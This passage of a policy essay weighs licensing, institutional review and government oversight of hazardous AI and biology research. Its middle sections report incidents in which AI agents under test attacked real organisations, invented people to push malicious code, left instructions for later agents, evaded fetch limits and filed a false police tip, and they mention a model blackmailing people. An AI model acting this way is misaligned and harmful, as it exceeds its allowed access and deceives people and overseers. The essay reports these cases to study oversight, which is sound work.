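The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), introduced by the Republican Rand Paul and the Democrat Gary Peters, would bar federal agencies from funding high-risk life-science research without approval from the board of a new agency. The board would have nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. All would hold security clearances so they could consider classified evidence. If a project became high-risk after it began, the researchers would have to pause it within 24 hours of noticing and notify the agency in writing within five days.

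Atanda and colleagues, citing a 2024 version, say the bill addresses research without federal funding, but the 2025 text does so only slightly. Applicants for federal money who declare high-risk work, or active research with a select agent or toxin, must disclose the funders of all their active research. The board could then ask them for more information, but it could veto only the federal award. A nonprofit that never applied for a federal award would not have to tell the board anything.

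The bill has made little progress. A Senate committee approved it in July 2025, and it reached the full Senate's calendar that September. Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* still listed that as the last action in June 2026. The House version was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would authorise $30 million a year for the board, according to BillTrack50. That would pay for far more expertise than any shared committee of nonprofits could afford.

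### An independent authority that people can talk to

*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which a federal agency would oversee private research from the start. The agency would not fund or promote the life sciences, except for research into safety. At present, at least eight programmes share oversight, and the agencies that pay for risky research often oversee it too.

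The authority's rules would apply to all research in the United States, whoever funded it. Its own panel would review work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Institutions would normally review other dual-use research themselves, but could ask the authority to do it. The authority could comment on an institution's decision but could overrule it only in extreme circumstances. Laboratories working with the most dangerous organisms would have to register, and the authority would look for unregistered laboratories by monitoring sales of specialised equipment, such as the protective suits worn in those with the highest security.

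Snyder and colleagues want the authority to treat most breaches as chances to learn. It would first help a laboratory fix a problem, then impose penalties gradually if the laboratory delayed or reoffended. It would penalise reckless or deliberate wrongdoing at once. A separate office would answer researchers' questions, and anyone who followed its advice would have legal protection.

A semi-independent incident board would collect reports of accidents and near misses. Nobody could use a report as the basis for a penalty or a civil judgment, except for recklessness, intentional misconduct or fraud. This would suit AI research well. A small nonprofit that loses a laptop containing jailbreaks, or finds that a model has escaped its sandbox, currently has good reason to keep quiet, so other groups can't learn from the mistake. The exception for recklessness might still deter the people with the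 most to report, but removing it would let reckless researchers escape punishment easily.

The United States once planned something like the advice office. Atanda and colleagues, summarising a later article by Snyder's group, explain that a national biosecurity board was meant to advise scientists on difficult dual-use experiments. Scientists rarely consulted it, and it stopped offering advice after a controversy over bird flu research in 2012.

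Congress has not created the authority. *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses a competing proposal by David Gillum for a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. Both proposals are about biology, so covering a jailbreak study or a deceptive model would require a different law.

### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has gone further with tests of whether an image model will produce indecent images of children. Making or possessing such an image is a crime there, even if it is a realistic computer-generated one, so a researcher risks committing an offence whenever a model fails the test. This risk made it hard to find out which models would produce these images.

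In November 2025, the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The government also promised to bring in experts to help prevent leaks of illegal material and protect the testers' wellbeing. The bill has since become law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

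As announced, the scheme approves organisations rather than individual experiments, and it relaxes an existing ban. Those features make it easy to support, because nobody could safely do the work without authorisation. But it would probably favour established charities and companies. An independent researcher who suspected that a model was producing abuse images would do better to tell an authorised group than to test the model.

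### Government institutes as reviewers

Both countries already have government bodies that employ experts in testing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers. It also funds outside research, gives away its testing software, and in 2025 supported a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The remit the department announced for CAISI in June 2025 includes voluntary agreements with developers and independent evaluators, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

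Neither institute appears to review outside projects unless it has funded, commissioned or joined them. The UK institute vets applications for its own grants, but that doesn't help a privately funded nonprofit with an alarming result. The nonprofit could write to either institute and might get useful advice, but neither is a regulator, so the reply wouldn't license the study or stop it.

An advice service would be a sensible addition to their work. Their staff already deal with the same hazards and can consult colleagues who have access to secrets. Barton-Cooper could have asked them whether the chemical-weapons answers were as dangerous as they looked. The main drawback is that both institutes depend on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, so they might hesitate to support a study that would embarrass one of those companies.

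### Delay

Government review is often slow. The new federal body aims to make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the full paperwork, "to the extent practicable". By comparison, Active Site's whole laboratory trial took about eight weeks. The policy provides for a 30-day review only in a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security. The government has also missed its own deadlines. The executive order allowed 120 days for the new dual-use policy, which took 441, and the DNA policy was 15 months late.

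Temporary restrictions can also last a long time. In 2025 the American government suspended 40 projects that it thought might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 about why the American rules are controversial. The suspensions were to continue under the new policy until agencies had put it into practice. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy could weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

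Snyder and colleagues heard similar fears from some life scientists. They reply that Canada, Switzerland and Britain have more unified regulation and research at least as productive as America's. Canada, for example, requires a licence for work with most human pathogens, whoever funds it. The comparison shows that licensing needn't ruin a country's science, though these countries might have been even more productive without it.

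Their other reply is that very few projects would need the strictest review. Between 2017 and 2024, only four went to the federal committee on enhanced pandemic pathogens. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 53 of the 368 who worked at federally funded institutions said their workplace did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents shared an employer or may have misunderstood the definition, but it is still hard to believe that there were only four such projects. A licensing system that caught all of them would be safer than the old system but would have more projects to review.

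### Political control

A government may have its own reasons to dislike a study. It may use the model being tested, or want its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals, and it can easily describe an embarrassing finding as a security risk. Research oversight is already a partisan subject in the United States. The opening section of the 2025 executive order accuses the Biden administration of "recklessness".

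The proposals include some protection against this. The Risky Research Review Act requires the president to appoint board members without regard to party, and allows the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Snyder and colleagues would let researchers appeal to a panel that includes outside experts, and would require the authority to publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could. They also want the authority to report to the president instead of a department, which would make it more independent of the agencies that fund research, but not of the president.

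The government's best qualification for judging these hazards is its access to secret intelligence, but relying on secret evidence also makes its decisions harder to appeal. If officials block a paper because of something an intelligence agency knows, they can't tell the researcher why, and the researcher can't show that they are wrong. A lawyer with a security clearance could help by seeing the evidence and arguing the researcher's side, as special advocates already do in some British immigration and terrorism cases.

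American courts are particularly reluctant to let the government stop publication in advance. In 1979 the government won a temporary order preventing the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no access to secrets and had relied on interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. By then, its attempt to suppress the article had made it famous.

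### Research that moves or hides

Strict rules in one country could drive research to another. A jailbreak study is easier to move than a laboratory with live cells and trained staff, because it needs only a laptop and relocating a laboratory is expensive. A team with members in several countries can assign the prompting to whoever works under the most lenient laws. The July 2026 policy encourages other countries to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it, but cannot compel them to.

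The objection that groups would move to avoid the law is weaker for established nonprofits. SecureBio and FAR.AI depend on funders, developers and staff who would probably be unhappy to see them evade a safety law. Rules that apply to everyone can also help careful groups, because careless competitors lose their advantage. NTI makes this point about DNA suppliers, some of which have had to compete with firms that skip safety checks.

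Hobbyists are harder to control because the state can enforce its rules only against people it can find. The operator of the MJ Rathbun agent stayed anonymous even after coming forward, and a licensing office would have known no better than Scott Shambaugh whom to contact. The threat of prosecution might have made the operator more careful, or it might have kept them from coming forward.

### Which computer experiments would need a licence?

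Biologists find it hard to define dangerous research even when they have an organism to examine. The July 2026 policy replaced a list of agents with a judgement about risk, and applies to work that experts would expect to have a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing a dangerous outcome. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was intended to discourage all research on infectious disease.

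A law on AI experiments would have no organism to start from. Its drafters could choose among several triggers for a licence, all of which have problems:

| Trigger for a licence | Studies it would cover | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model about dangerous pathogens | Jailbreak studies and many capability evaluations | It would also cover students, doctors and journalists |
| Using a model without safeguards | Tests of what a model could do for a determined attacker | Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards in private |
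| Teaching novices a hazardous procedure with AI | Uplift studies | The law would need a list of procedures, which could itself help an attacker |
| Getting a result above a set level of danger | Only the most alarming studies | The researcher has the result before needing the licence |

Britain's scheme for testing image models avoids this problem because the law had already defined the illegal output. Virology has no equivalent definition, and an answer that is harmless in a textbook may be dangerous at the end of a long conversation. To copy the British approach, a government would first have to make it a crime to obtain certain answers from a chatbot, and then decide whom to exempt.

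The third trigger is probably the most workable, especially if the law covered only organised studies that give novices a model without safeguards and use procedures for a short list of pathogens. Active Site's trial would not have needed a licence, because it used harmless materials. A study like the one by SecureBio and Scale AI might have needed one, depending on which pathogens were listed. Such projects need money, staff and dozens of volunteers, so a regulator could find them fairly easily. But so could a funder or an IRB, and the law would still miss a person working alone with a downloaded model.

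## What the disagreement turns on, and the evidence

Much of the disagreement about who should review hazardous research is about facts. A licensing law looks reasonable to someone who believes that published jailbreaks help terrorists and that officials can recognise a dangerous study in advance, but anyone who doubts either claim may see it as a waste of effort. There are few measurements on most of these points, so people reason from medicine, biology or computer security.

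### How much danger the research adds

The case for licences, or for a committee that can veto a paper, depends on whether the research gives attackers something they couldn't easily find elsewhere. If it rarely does, self-review and a safe harbour would be enough for most computer-based studies.

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which someone caused serious harm with a published dangerous-capability evaluation, a researcher's jailbreak or a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because attackers don't disclose what research they used, and the worst misuse would be rare even if the research were quite dangerous. In 2012, for example, journals published two studies on how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and no attack is known to have followed. But even if the chance of an attack were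 an alarming 1% a year, there would be an 87% chance of seeing none in 14 years.

Al-Zawahiri's 1999 email is still the best-documented case of a warning giving terrorists an idea, but he was reacting to general talk rather than a published method.

Computer security has a clearer example of a method doing harm after it became public. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later, attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot should be less harmful after a fix, because the developer can update the model for everyone at once. A method for stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model is more like the stolen tool, because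 nobody can update the copies people have already downloaded.

The case is also an argument against secrecy. The agency had reportedly known about the flaw for years and told Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar reason for publishing their uplift results, but no one has measured how much faster governments or developers respond when such results are public.

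Publication might also make models more dangerous, because they learn from text on the internet. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic investigated why Claude had chosen to blackmail people, and came to believe the behaviour originated in online text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Papers about deceptive models are part of that text. But Anthropic was describing the internet in general, where films, novels and news stories about hostile AI must far outnumber safety papers, so this is a very weak reason to withhold a paper. The company also says newer models no longer behave this way.

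Developers could use records they already have to answer much of the question of whether publishing jailbreaks leads to misuse. They could count how many accounts tried a jailbreak in the month before researchers published it and the month after, and check how many of the new users then asked for something dangerous. A sharp rise would justify longer delays before publication, and perhaps requiring a committee's approval. If hardly anyone copied the method, the case for a veto over jailbreak papers would be much weaker.

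For biology, a team could run an uplift study on the research itself. Every participant would get a chatbot and a harmless laboratory task, and half would also get a published evaluation to read. If the readers did no better than the others, that would be decent evidence that the evaluation's details add little for novices, but it would not show whether they help an expert who is stuck on one step.

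### Whether reviewers can see a hazard coming

Every form of prior review assumes that reviewers can tell a dangerous study from a harmless one before it begins. Most measurements of review decisions come from medical ethics committees, which look for risks to participants. These measurements show how consistently committees decide, but not how well a committee would spot an information hazard.

The most useful measurements come from sending one study to many committees. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) compared the minutes from three such exercises in England. A "provisional" verdict in the table means the researchers had to change or clarify something before the committee would approve the study. The consistency score is the share of a committee's comments, grouped by topic, that covered topics raised by more than half of the committees.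 A score of 1 would mean a committee raised nothing unusual. The last column is calculated from the split in the verdicts.

| Study under review | Committees | Verdicts | Average consistency score | Chance that two randomly chosen committees gave different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 0.23 | 51% |
| A "safer sleep box" for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 0.35 | 39% |
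| Blood transfusions in premature babies | 12 | 9 favourable in the end, 3 unfavourable | 0.32 | 41% |

Two committees deciding by coin toss would disagree 50% of the time, so these verdicts depended heavily on which committee reviewed the study. Trace and Kolstoe note that earlier research had generally found that committees agreed more on verdicts than on the reasons for them.

The figures from the first two studies probably exaggerate the problem, because the committees couldn't question the researchers as they normally would. In the transfusion study, the committees believed the application was real, and most of them spoke to a researcher. All 12 noticed the application's most controversial feature, that babies would take part unless their parents objected, but they disagreed about whether this was acceptable. The herbal medicine study is more worrying, because the minutes of 5 of the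 15 committees contain no comment on side effects or on what would happen if an infection got worse. A second committee reading the same application would often have caught what the first one missed, which supports using two reviewers who don't confer beforehand.

Some committees miss much more than that. *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes an undercover test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its investigators invented a medical device and asked three commercial IRBs to approve a study of it. One, Coast, did. Coast later announced it was closing, with about 300 trials still active, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

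Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* points out that the investigators had picked the three boards that asked for the least paperwork at the start, and that two of them still refused. One failure in three is therefore not an estimate of how often commercial boards fail. But a researcher looking for an easy approval could pick a board the same way. Privately funded nonprofits usually choose their own IRB, so a funder that requires approval would do well to choose the board too.

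Nobody has measured how much harm IRBs prevent. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains that a direct test would need a comparison group exposed to research risks without review, which would be very difficult or impossible to arrange. In 2023 GAO was still recommending that federal agencies bring people together to find ways to evaluate the boards' effectiveness. Anyone who proposes a new committee for AI research is therefore copying an institution whose benefits are plausible but unmeasured.

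### Studies that went wrong after review

Reviewers recognised the problem with the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, but the study went ahead. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to argue with them. Over four months, AI models posted 1,783 comments there without the users' knowledge, according to The Decoder. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes some of the false identities the models used, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

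For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent.

The university's ethics committee saw the plan in advance and called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow all of the platform's rules, according to a university spokesperson in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't legally binding. The researchers didn't tell users about the study until afterwards and admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, arguing that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

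The Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, but they evidently didn't count a false claim to be a rape victim as harmful. Sage adopted a similar check after the AI Village emails. It has the same limit, because a person who approves each message will stop only what that person considers harmful.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal, and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado, who studies research ethics, called the experiment one of the worst violations she had ever seen. The failure seems to have been more in enforcement than in foresight, because following the committee's second and third recommendations would have prevented most of what people objected to. The case supports giving reviewers binding powers,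 at least over experiments on people who haven't consented. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure in July 2026, when its own staff misjudged a risk despite their long experience testing models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge inside a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. As was normal in such tests, the developers' misuse filters were off and the agents had access to the open internet.

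In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up traffic through an anonymity network. AISI contained the incident within about an hour and has found no resulting harm, though it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

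AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A committee that approved the plan in 2025 would have made the same mistake unless it had to review the plan again whenever the models changed. An outsider might also have asked why the agents could message strangers when they needed the internet only to download tools, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

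Outside testers had already made a related mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by a single evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when it was assembling material for METR and came across transcripts that the first search had missed.

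The January incident is modest evidence for outside review, because the prospect of showing records to someone else led Anthropic to find something its own search had missed. It also illustrates why disclosure matters, since AISI might have restricted internet access before its July tests if Anthropic had noticed and published the incident in January.

In October, Anthropic reported a further set of cases, this time from both evaluations and everyday internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

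- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

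The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

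Like the instruction Sage gave to AI Village, the instruction to perform tasks on random pages would sooner or later involve people who had not agreed to take part. A reviewer who knew about Sage's emails would have had a good chance of seeing this flaw, though no reviewer could have predicted a false murder tip.

In all these cases, somebody at least had a chance to consider the plan. Biologists' experience suggests that many hazardous studies never reach a reviewer. According to Atanda and colleagues, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity acknowledged that earlier federal policies on dual-use and pandemic-pathogen research had caught only a small fraction of the relevant work. The board also complained that the process wasn't transparent and didn't engage researchers early enough. The board was giving its expert judgement rather than a count, but it had little reason to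 exaggerate the weakness of a system it had helped to design. Its assessment suggests that deciding which studies need review may be harder than reviewing them.

A blind test could show how well reviewers spot hazards in AI research. The organisers could collect the original plans of 20 studies, including several that later went wrong, remove anything that identifies them and give them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. They would then count the hazards the reviewers caught and the harmless studies they flagged by mistake. Ten reviewers spending ten hours each at $150 an hour would cost $15,000. If outsiders caught many more problems than the teams' own colleagues, that would be good evidence for an independent committee. If neither group caught many, funders would do better to spend the money on monitoring studies while they run.

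### What review costs a small team

Groups that favour self-review worry that anything more formal would cost too much or take too long. Most of the fees are modest for an organisation, but even WCG's basic charge of $3,640 would take 18% of a lone researcher's $20,000 grant.

Delay is harder to measure and probably more expensive. If a nonprofit with five employees spends $500,000 a year on salaries, six idle weeks cost it about $58,000, nearly ten times WCG's bill for an uplift study with two amendments. That is close to a worst case, since a sensible team would do other work while it waited.

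Published waiting times vary widely. A commercial board quoted IFP seven days for a simple study, while *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that lost an estimated six to eight months because it needed approval from several boards. A small nonprofit with one laboratory and one IRB should avoid most of that delay, but a group that needs an IRB, a biosafety committee and a panel on information hazards could face a milder version of it.

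The English exercises suggest that applicants should allow time for a second round of review. Of the 47 committees in Trace and Kolstoe's three comparisons, only one approved the study outright. English committees normally meet once a month and consider about six studies in a four-hour meeting, or about 40 minutes each. A team that misses one meeting and then has to revise its application could easily wait two months, longer than some AI developers take to release a new model. Commercial boards meet more often, and expedited review avoids the full meeting.

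There is much less evidence on whether review stops useful studies. The survey by Bo and colleagues and the Stanford survey suggest that few researchers see review as a serious obstacle. But both reached people who were still doing research, so they may have missed those who gave up on a risky project because of the paperwork.

The Zurich experiment shows how review can prevent one version of a study without preventing all research on the subject. If the researchers had followed their committee's advice, they could not have run the experiment in secret. They might still have worked with the forum's moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. The moderators also pointed to OpenAI, which had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, with no unwitting participants. That safer method probably reveals less about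 how people respond in a real argument.

Restricting live internet access involves the same trade-off. Anthropic has ended this access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). AISI is building finer controls instead, and now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. Both changes should prevent accidents, but an agent confined to imitation websites may behave differently from one on the real internet, and researchers will learn less about how agents behave there.

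A large funder could measure these burdens fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign 60 low-hazard projects, half to a full committee and half to a short form, then compare how long they took to start, how much their designs changed and how many the researchers abandoned. If the committee added two weeks and researchers abandoned few projects, the complaint about delay would be much weaker. The funder couldn't ethically do this with the most dangerous projects, for which delay matters most, but the results would still show how much of the delay comes from ordinary administration.

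### Whom review would reach

Committees and funders can review only the people who come to them. Critics therefore expect review to burden careful groups while reckless ones carry on as before. Supporters of licensing share this worry but want to solve it with a law that applies to everyone.

A 2021 analysis of research using Reddit data, cited in Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, found that only 13.9% of the studies mentioned an institutional review board or something similar. This doesn't establish that few researchers seek review, because authors don't always report a review they had, and many of these studies only read public posts, which often doesn't require approval. It is also weak evidence about hazardous AI research, for which nobody seems to have made a comparable count.

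Careful groups as well as reckless ones have caused incidents in the past two years. The University of Zurich, AISI, Anthropic and Sage are all identifiable organizations with staff who answer complaints, and any of them could have submitted a plan to an outside reviewer. Only the MJ Rathbun agent belonged to someone who answered to nobody. This comparison is biased, because AISI and Anthropic found their own incidents and chose to publish them, while a hobbyist has no security team to notice strange traffic. Even so, a review limited to cooperative groups would cover some serious accidents.

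Cooperative groups also tend to have the most capable models. AISI, for example, tested a version of Mythos 5 that was not for sale, with its cyber filters disabled. A person working alone with a downloaded model usually has a weaker one, so an accident should do less damage. This is an inference from how developers grant access, not a measurement of risk, and it holds only while open models lag behind. Once anyone can download a model that invents fake people to get malicious code accepted, the careful groups will no longer be the ones running the most dangerous experiments.

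Reviewing a research plan protects mainly against carelessness and bad judgement, because someone who intends harm can still write an excellent plan. Some malicious people work inside institutions with plenty of rules. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

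Such a person might also forge the approval. In 2009, GAO's undercover investigators got the US health department to register an IRB that didn't exist and to accept an assurance for federal funding from an invented company. The department may check more carefully now, but a developer that gives researchers access to a model without safeguards still shouldn't treat a certificate from an unfamiliar board as proof until it has spoken to the board.

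To find out where the most hazardous unreviewed work comes from, a research team could take a random sample of public jailbreak collections, altered models and agent projects, and ask the people behind them who, if anyone, had reviewed the work. Experts who didn't know the answers would rate how dangerous each project was. If most of the worst projects came from funded groups with staff, grant conditions could cover them. If the worst came from anonymous accounts, controls that work without the researcher's cooperation would make more sense, such as checks by DNA suppliers and by the websites that host models. The sample would miss work that people keep private, including jailbreak collections that careful researchers have decided not to publish.
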